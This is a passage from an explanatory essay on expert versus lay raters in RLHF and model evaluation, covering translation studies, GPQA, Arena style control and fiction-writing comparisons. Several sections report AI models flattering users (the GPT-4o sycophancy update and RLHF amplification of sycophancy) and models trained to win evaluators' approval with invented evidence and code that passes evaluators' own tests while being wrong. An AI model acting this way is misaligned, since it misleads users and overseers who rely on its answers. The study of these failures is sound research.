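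The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual contest, adopted some of these ideas in 2019. It used only original texts and showed sentences in document order, but its raters were still crowdworkers and researchers. An English-to-Czech system that had beaten a human translation the year before now lost to one. The texts and the human translations had also changed, so the new procedure may not be the only cause of the reversal, but the reversal didn't require expert raters.

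Further tests of expertise gave mixed results. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, re-examined three claims from the 2019 contest with eight translators and six non-translators who knew both languages well. Each group judged about 300 sentences per language pair:

- For English to German, neither group significantly preferred the human or the machine, so the claim of parity survived.
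- For English to Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation, and by similar margins.
- For German to English, the two translators preferred the better of two human translations to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%. The only non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%.

If the translators were right, the non-translator did worse than chance on German-to-English, picking the better translation in only 22% of the comparisons that weren't ties. More votes like these would then have made the error look more certain. But this is one person, and the non-translators did well on Russian. Expertise seems to matter a lot in some comparisons and hardly at all in others that look similar.

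When lay raters cannot tell which answer is better, they may sometimes lack context rather than expertise. Developers could try giving them the whole conversation, the relevant documents and more time before paying for specialists.

### When professionals mark every error

A much larger study gives the best evidence on how much raters' knowledge matters once they have context. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) warned that as translations improve, noise and bias in the ratings can hide real differences in quality. They took about 1,400 English-to-German passages and 2,000 Chinese-to-English passages from the 2020 WMT contest and collected new ratings of ten translations of each. Humans produced three of the ten translations for English to German and two of the ten for Chinese to English.

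The researchers rated the translations in three ways, always with the surrounding document available:

- Crowdworkers rated each passage from 0 to 6.
- Six professional translators for each language pair used the same scale.
- Six other professionals for each pair highlighted every error they found, up to five per passage, and classified it by type and severity. A major error cost 5 points and most minor ones cost 1, so a lower total is better.

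Comparing the crowdworkers with the professionals who used the same scale isolates the effect of expertise fairly well. The professionals also gave three ratings per passage instead of one, but with so many passages this should matter little. On English to German, the crowdworkers' averages for the ten translations ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. On Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh, whereas the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second.

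The marked errors show that the crowdworkers missed a real difference in quality. The best German machine translation had an error score of 2.02, more than twice the scores of the two ordinary human translations (0.75 and 0.91). Yet the crowdworkers rated it 5.11, only slightly below the 5.31 and 5.20 they gave the human translations.

Toral had asked whether such differences should count, since most people who use machine translation are not translators and may never notice them. That is a fair question about style, but a mistranslation can mislead readers who don't notice it. Freitag and colleagues got almost the same ranking when they counted only accuracy errors, or only major errors, so the differences weren't mainly stylistic.

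One German translation shows that crowdworkers can share a bias, which is worse than noise because adding more raters with the same bias doesn't correct it. A linguist had reworded an existing human translation as freely as possible while keeping its meaning. Professionals using the 0-to-6 scale ranked it third, above every machine system. Crowdworkers ranked two machine systems above it, and WMT's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had put it last on their standardized scores. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

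The professionals who marked errors and those who used a simple scale ranked the ten translations nearly identically overall, so the scale was enough to compare systems. They agreed much less on individual passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Ignoring ties, that means they ordered roughly three in four pairs of passages the same way. This lower agreement is more relevant to RLHF, which learns from judgments of individual answers. Experts who only state a preference may be discarding much of what they know.

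Expert ratings are also noisy. Freitag and colleagues estimated that they would need 951 error-marked passages per system to closely reproduce their full ranking for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English. On the Chinese texts, individual professionals' average error scores differed from the overall mean by up to about 30%. Good raters reduce the number of judgments a developer needs, but hard material increases it.

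Most automatic metrics matched the professionals' error-based ranking of systems better than WMT's human raters did. For Chinese to English, the WMT raters' ranking even correlated negatively with the professionals'. But the metrics did well only when they compared machine translations with each other, so the result doesn't justify replacing the crowd with a program. When the comparison included human translations, the metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. The metrics had the most trouble recognizing the translations that the professionals rated highest.

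Metrics can also fail once developers train against them. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking for every language pair but one, yet human raters placed it considerably lower. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that this may be because its developers had used automatic metrics as a training signal. This looks like over-optimization, which the automatic scores alone would not have revealed.

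### What professional translators prefer now

Professionals clearly preferred human translation in 2021, but that preference has not lasted. For most language pairs in the 2025 contest, professional translators marked errors in documents and scored each passage out of 100. Human translations reached the top group, meaning those that no translation outside the group significantly beat, in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10.

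The machine's translations may often have been better, so this doesn't show that professionals have lost the ability to judge. Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations contained errors and may not have been edited as carefully as a published book or a legal document would be. They also acknowledge that raters' tastes in style and vocabulary may have affected the results.

Professional credentials evidently don't guarantee consistent scores. The correlation between raters' scores for the same passages was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had three raters, but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, which had about 40.

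A follow-up study, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), used the Japanese texts to look for ways to improve it. Professional translators marked errors in ten translations of each of 38 English documents, including one translation by a human. The same raters saw one translation at a time for some documents, and two, three or four side by side for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the human in all four setups, by between 1.4 and 4.9 points out of 100.

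Those gaps are small next to the disagreement between raters. When two professionals scored the same translation, their scores differed by 17 to 20 points on average. The researchers can still rank the systems because they average over many passages, but a single expert's judgment says little about such a small difference. Translation has reached the stage where even experts need many judgments to separate the leading candidates. (Whether models can outgrow their expert raters altogether is a further question.)

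How researchers present the translations also matters. Showing three at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54 and the average disagreement between raters from 20 points to 17. In a smaller test, clearer instructions and a simpler scale reduced disagreement from about 16 points to 13. These gains are modest, but the changes take little effort and can be used with lay raters as well as experts. The first result also supports the usual practice in RLHF of showing raters more than one answer.

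### Questions that a web search doesn't settle

Most bilingual people can at least partly judge a translation. Lay raters have much less basis for judging answers to specialist science questions, even when they are careful and can look things up.

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, measured how far non-experts fall behind experts on difficult science questions. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Experts wrote them so that a web search wouldn't easily reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original scores. Skilled non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, and GPT-4 got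 39%.

Scores on four-option questions can be roughly converted into accuracy at comparing two answers. Suppose the non-experts knew the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed on the rest. They would score 0.12 + 0.88/4, or 34%. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would choose correctly 0.12 + 0.88/2, or 56%, of the time. By the same reasoning, the experts would choose correctly about 77% of the time.

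At those rates, a reliable majority would take about 185 non-expert votes or 7 expert ones. This assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. If a wrong option tempts many people, the non-experts' majority would be less reliable, and possibly worse than a coin flip on some questions.

The conversion also leaves out the model's explanation, which chatbot raters have and the test-takers did not. A good explanation might help a lay reader see why an answer is right, and a fluent but mistaken one might mislead them. GPQA doesn't measure either effect, so it's better evidence about what non-experts can work out on their own than about how they would vote.

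Models have since scored much higher. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 95.45% correctly, or 189 of the 198 questions in a harder subset called Diamond. This figure isn't directly comparable with the experts' 65%, which covers the full set, because Diamond includes only questions that the experts who checked them answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

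Non-experts comparing two answers from models this strong would usually see two correct ones. When one was wrong, they would probably still not know which after half an hour of searching. A developer doesn't need their votes on GPQA, because it has an answer key. Votes matter more for open-ended work, such as a treatment plan or a research proposal, where an error can be just as hard to see and there is no answer key.

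## What votes reward when correctness is hard to see

Raters who can't tell which answer is correct still have to choose one. If they choose at random, their errors mostly cancel out over many votes. But if they share a bias toward longer or friendlier answers, the reward model learns that bias, and more votes only make its estimate of the bias more precise.

### Quality and appearance in one vote

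Suppose the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*a* × quality gap + *b* × appearance gap)

The function σ turns the total into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does: σ(*x*) = exp(*x*) / (exp(*x*) + 1). The quality gap is how much better A is than B. The appearance gap is how much better A looks than B, perhaps because it is longer, tidier or more confident. The number *a* measures how well the rater detects quality, and *b* measures how strongly appearance sways the rater.

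If A is better by 1 and B is better-looking by 1, the formula becomes σ(*a* − *b*). The values in this table are invented, and *b* is 0.5 for everyone.

| Rater | *a* | Chance of picking A | Gap between scores, in A's favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Lay rater, easy question | 1 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Lay rater, hard question | 0.1 | 40% | −0.4 |

On the hard question, the lay rater votes based on appearance because they can detect little else, not because they care more about it than the expert does. A reward model trained on such votes would score the worse answer higher.

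A language model can raise its score by improving either quality or appearance. One unit of appearance raises the score as much as a quarter of a unit of quality under the expert's votes, and as much as five units of quality under the lay rater's votes on the hard question. Appearance is probably also easier to improve, since a model can learn to add headings without learning any medicine.

The example assumes that experts and lay raters have the same *b*. If experts especially liked technical vocabulary, for example, their advantage would shrink.

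*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that shared working conditions can give many raters the same bias. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal that bias.

### How training enlarges a small bias

The best-studied bias of this kind is a preference for agreement. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In theory, RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model ends with each answer having a probability proportional to

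*q* × exp(*β* × score)

where *q* is the answer's original probability and *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections. That gap corresponds to raters choosing agreement in 62% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, the formula gives these results:

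| Strength of training (*β*) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 97% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. (The penalty of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT corresponds to a *β* of 50, although real training probably stops well short of the theoretical result.)

The same mathematics implies that stronger training makes the model less sycophantic if corrections score higher, so it matters how often reward models favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

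They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

The 30–40% figure is only a rough guide to ordinary use, because Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from those it would write without such instructions. They also didn't trace the reward models' scores to particular votes. For that link, they rely on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

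On Arena and in ChatGPT, the person who votes usually wrote the prompt, so someone who holds a mistaken belief also judges the answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues expect such votes to produce more sycophantic models than votes from independent raters, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a developer could reduce sycophancy by having other people, even non-experts, judge the answers to users' prompts.

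They also propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. But to apply the penalty, a developer has to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer agrees with one. On specialist questions, the developer would still need experts to identify the false beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

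OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2 it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

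Adding a second reward signal can weaken an existing safeguard because training responds to the total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and users' clicks add 0.5 before weighting. If the developer gives the clicks a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer still loses 0.1 points overall. At a weight of 0.8, it gains 0.1, and training begins to encourage flattery.

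OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the clicks. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said each change might have contributed. It said thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data in training risky. One bad update doesn't show that, and developers have trained on user reactions with good results.

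The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial measured clicks, choices between answers and patterns of use. The model had been trained on much the same reactions, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing flaws in that training. A larger trial would have reduced the noise but not the bias.

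The testers' doubts are only modest evidence for the value of experts. The testers specialized in designing models' behavior, not in medicine or law, and they worried about tone and style without explicitly mentioning sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often they had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. It did promise to block future launches over such concerns even when user trials look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release.

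### Training models that convince their evaluators

A model can win approval without being right by agreeing with users or by arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,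 and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the passage model separately with two reward models, one based on Arena votes and one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

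| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong answers accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the second row, evaluators did worse than a coin flip after training. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

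The trained passage model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass evaluators' own tests. In one example, its incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program was also incorrect and failed the evaluator's first test, but it passed 58% of the full set.

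When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The team didn't compare evaluators of different skill levels, so the study can't show whether more skilled evaluators would have been misled less. But the programming evaluators already knew Python well, which suggests that relevant skill isn't enough to keep people from being misled when they have little time.

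Part of the evidence has since weakened. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and reported their results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected to a major machine learning conference. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were never given the passages, so their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was correct.

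The critics repeated the experiment based on Arena votes with a newer model that could read the whole passage, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the other passage experiment or the programming experiment. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

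Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* The team said many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that it had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources. The original paper mentions neither choice, so its claim to have studied a standard RLHF setup now looks too strong.

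Together, though, the two experiments fit the vote formula well. Without the passage, *a* was close to zero, and the model could raise its score only by sounding convincing. With the passage, correct answers could score higher, and the model learned to give them. The critics also changed the language model, so the comparison isn't clean. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. Still, access to the relevant text seems to have mattered most, and a developer can give that to raters of any kind.

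### Style control on Arena

Arena's operators have long known that voters respond to style. They argue that statistics can correct for it, and since 2024 they have published rankings that do so. The method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, amounts to estimating the vote formula from real votes. (LMSYS is the research group that created Chatbot Arena.)

The ordinary ranking uses only the names of the two models and the winner. Style control adds the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The regression finds the model scores and style effects that together best predict the votes. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the length effect accounts for part of its success, and its score falls.

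LMSYS divided each difference by the total for both answers, so an extra 20 tokens counts for much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. This means that if two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, by one standard deviation, the longer answer should win 56% of the time. That advantage is modest, but many models were nearly tied. After adjusting for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

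Four measurements can't capture everything that makes an answer attractive. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, as classified by a language model. Rankings shifted again, with Grok-3 falling and Claude 3.7 rising. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Medical or legal advice often calls for a neutral tone, so a model trained on these votes could learn the wrong tone for it.

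### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

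Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it tightened its policy. Its earlier rules hadn't expressly forbidden customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. Meta had labeled the model experimental but didn't say that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

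The episode provides a rough test of style control. With style control on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd place. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in helpfulness, and small score differences separated many of the models in between. But style control didn't account for emojis or tone at the time, and the experimental version fell further once Arena added them to the correction.

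### Choosing the version that voters like

A developer can exploit voters' tastes without training on any votes, by testing many versions of a model on Arena and publishing the score of the most popular one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before launching Llama 4. Many of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

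The best of 27 versions might have scored highest by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. In their simulations, picking the best of many versions could add far more than this 17-point gap, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

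Arena objects in *Our Response* that the researchers arbitrarily chose how much the simulated versions vary, and that these gains depend on that choice. Arena estimates that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal opponent. The advantage then disappears as new votes arrive.

New votes correct for luck, as Arena says, but not for voters' biases. If one version won because it used more emojis, new visitors would probably like the emojis too, and its score would stay high. Arena thinks it is good that testing helps developers find the version people like best, but that is true only to the extent that people like it for good reasons.

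To examine what a model learns from Arena data, Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. The first result column shows how often each version beat a Llama model on difficult Arena prompts, and the second shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
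|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate doubled without any gain in knowledge. Arena points out that a language model, not human voters, judged these contests, so the result doesn't show how much a model would rise on Arena itself. The improvement may also have a benign explanation. Of the prompts Arena users sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. A model could gain from practicing on the questions people actually ask, and MMLU wouldn't measure that. The experiment shows that success on Arena-style prompts can improve separately from knowledge, but it doesn't isolate style as the cause.

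### A critic with something to sell

Surge AI, the harshest critic of Arena's votes, reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. Surge sells human judgments, including experts' judgments, to AI developers, so it would profit if developers stopped relying on free votes.

With only two possible choices, a reviewer would disagree with about half of votes cast by coin flip, so Surge's figure would mean that Arena's votes contain no useful information. The experts whom Chiang and colleagues recruited disagreed with Arena voters only 17–27% of the time, though on contests that were easier to judge. Surge's figure is weak evidence about Arena as a whole because Surge doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties, any of which could account for much of the difference.

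Surge gives two examples of voters choosing a wrong answer. In one, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other, it claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Neither mistake takes an expert to catch. The voters needed more care or time, which a developer could get by paying ordinary raters to check facts.

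### How much statistics can fix

Statistical correction can remove a bias if someone has measured it properly, so Surge is too quick to dismiss it as an attempt to turn garbage into gold. But some influences on voters are hard to measure, and the ones that are easy to measure may be signs of quality.

*compar:IA* (2026), written by the organizers of an arena run by the French government, lists several influences on votes that a count of headings would miss. It says that voters may favor more confident answers even when the information is no better, and that the opening of an answer can affect them disproportionately. Voters may also prefer answers that arrive faster, and speed can't be detected from the text.

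Reward models can add biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models on answers altered to introduce particular flaws. The reward models favored jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did, and correcting an Arena ranking does not fix this bias.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, made the most thorough test of style correction so far, using about 137,000 votes from the French arena. Correcting for formatting, length, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's live ranking, a simpler correction for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

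Correcting the ranking for formatting slightly reduced its agreement with all seven independent tests of ability that the researchers checked, although every difference was small enough to be chance. If the correction had removed bias and kept quality, agreement should have increased. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation was 0.75 for the raw ranking, 0.74 after correcting for formatting and 0.66 after correcting for everything.

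These tests mostly cover mathematics, science and programming, so they may be a poor guide to how well models answer the everyday questions people ask on the French arena. Some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3, also had no matching score on the main test. But the results give no reason to think the corrected ranking is more accurate.

In the French data, models that used more formatting tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. One explanation is that good models also format their answers well. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and often better, as LMSYS acknowledged when it introduced style control, so subtracting the effect of length removes some quality along with the bias. To separate style from quality, researchers would have to show people the same content in different styles, and neither arena's analysis does this.

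Voters' engagement may also have affected the French votes. A one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning among people who voted after a single exchange, but only 3% higher odds among those who had continued the conversation. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that people choose whether to continue, so the conversation itself may not have changed how they judged.

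Even a perfect correction would have a more basic limit, because it reduces *b* without changing *a*. For the lay rater on the hard question, *a* is 0.1. Suppose length contributes 0.2 to the pull of appearance and a confident tone contributes the other 0.3. Without correction, the better answer's expected share of the votes is 40%. Correcting for length raises it to 45%, so the better answer still loses. Correcting for tone as well raises it to 52.5%.

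The right answer now wins, but narrowly. By the earlier formula, the developer would need about 1,100 such votes on the pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time. On the easy question, about ten corrected lay votes or three expert votes would be enough.

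## Where experts and other readers disagree

Correcting for style can remove some of what misleads lay raters, but it can't help them notice mistakes. Experts are worth paying for only if they notice more, and the most direct test is to have both groups judge the same answers. In translation, professionals often saw differences that crowdworkers missed. The most thorough comparison outside translation is in fiction, where judgments can't be checked against correct answers.

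### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers compete with language models. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US graduate degree in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of a famous author such as Margaret Atwood or Haruki Murakami. For each passage, they received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what to include. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

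In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors, using the same instructions and excerpts as the writers. In the fine-tuned condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model summarize each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summary back into the author's prose. They left out the passage the model would later have to imitate. This training used no preference data.

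Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same content, in random order and without knowing who had written either. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the famous author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style.

The 28 writers served as the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, a site for research participants. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, for a total of 10,920 choices. Everyone had to explain their choices, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. This table shows how often each group chose the AI passage:

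| Comparison | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, fidelity | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, fidelity | 74% | 80% |

The first two rows are converted from odds ratios. For trained readers judging the quality of prompted AI writing, the paper gives an odds ratio of 0.13, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Readers had to pick one or the other, so this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so these readers chose the AI passage 36 times for every 100 times they chose the human one, or 27% of the time. They chose the human passage less than three times as often as the AI one, although the paper describes its results as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing.

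Trained readers judged the human passages to be better than those from prompted AI, while general readers favored the AI passages. A reward model trained on the trained readers' choices would score the human passages about 1.0 points higher on average, while one trained on the general readers' choices would score the AI passages 0.3 points higher. If a developer pooled the votes, with four general readers for each trained reader, the AI passages would win 51% of the time. A reward model trained on those votes would learn almost nothing about which kind of writing is better, much as in the invented medical example.

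Trained readers also agreed with each other far more. On prompted passages, their kappa was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for fidelity, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for general readers. One general reader's vote therefore hardly predicts another's, which is a problem for developers who collect a single vote on each pair. The low figures don't prove that general readers were careless or mistaken. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected them to agree less because their tastes vary.

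### How far fine-tuning closed the gap

Fine-tuning cut the difference between the groups from 31 points to 12 on quality, and from 22 to 6 on fidelity. The two conditions also differed in their authors and models, but the AI's share of quality votes rose for 24 of the 30 authors who appeared in both. (General readers cast most of those votes, so the author-level figures mainly reflect their taste.)

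A companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports a sharper drop in the gap between trained and lay readers. It used the same 28 trained readers but a smaller group of 131 lay readers, and it counted each pair once, by majority vote. Trained readers preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of prompted pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, the gap fell to 6.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

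In the larger study, the groups still differed significantly after fine-tuning. The results don't conflict, because the companion paper counted only 90 fine-tuned pairs, while the larger study analyzed 2,160 separate judgments of their quality. Majority voting also tends to push percentages away from 50%, which probably explains why the trained readers' preference for human prose looks stronger in the companion paper.

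Even if the gap had disappeared, the two groups might still have disagreed about many individual passages. In the companion paper, trained readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's passage in 62% of pairs, and lay readers did in 69%. With those totals, the groups could have chosen the same passage in anywhere from 31% to 93% of pairs. How often they chose the same passage matters more for RLHF than the totals do.

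Trained readers' agreement on quality rose after fine-tuning to a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.12 for general readers. Trained readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time, so they must have agreed in many pairs that the human passage was better. General readers' votes would have been a poor way to identify those pairs.

### Real faults or familiar habits

Trained readers may have marked down the prompted AI writing because it was bad, or because they recognized habits they associate with AI.

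The trained readers' explanations suggest that they noticed real faults. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that these readers wrote an average of 126 words, compared with 79 for lay readers, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' motives and what the imagery contributed. Lay readers more often praised writing for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences.

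Trained readers sometimes picked out the same detail independently. Two of them, for example, criticized the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, which is a weakness in a story no matter who wrote it.

The evidence that trained readers were reacting to habits of AI writing comes from Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. In the prompted condition, trained readers were much less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores. After fine-tuning, this relationship largely disappeared.

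The Pangram scores add very little evidence that trained readers were detecting AI beyond the main result, which is that they preferred the human passages. Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score is almost a label for who wrote the passage. For fidelity, a high score cut the odds of being chosen by a factor of 6.3, which is the reciprocal of the main odds ratio of 0.16.

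The researchers estimated that clichés explained 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and trained readers' choices, and that three measurable features of the writing, including clichés, together explained 25%. Clichés are a real fault as well as an AI habit. The rest of the link could come from subtler faults that the researchers didn't measure, or from readers recognizing AI.

Fine-tuning reduced the clichés and made the passages harder to identify as AI, so the change in trained readers' preferences fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers could ask readers to guess who wrote each passage, or add clichés to the human passages and see whether trained readers penalize those clichés as much as they do in AI passages.

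There is also some reason to doubt the trained readers' taste. They judged passages by fellow writers from similar programs, so part of their agreement may come from shared training. That can't be the whole explanation, because they later preferred the fine-tuned AI to those same writers. Experts, too, can reward polish. In interviews afterwards, one of the trained readers worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen easier passages over more original ones.

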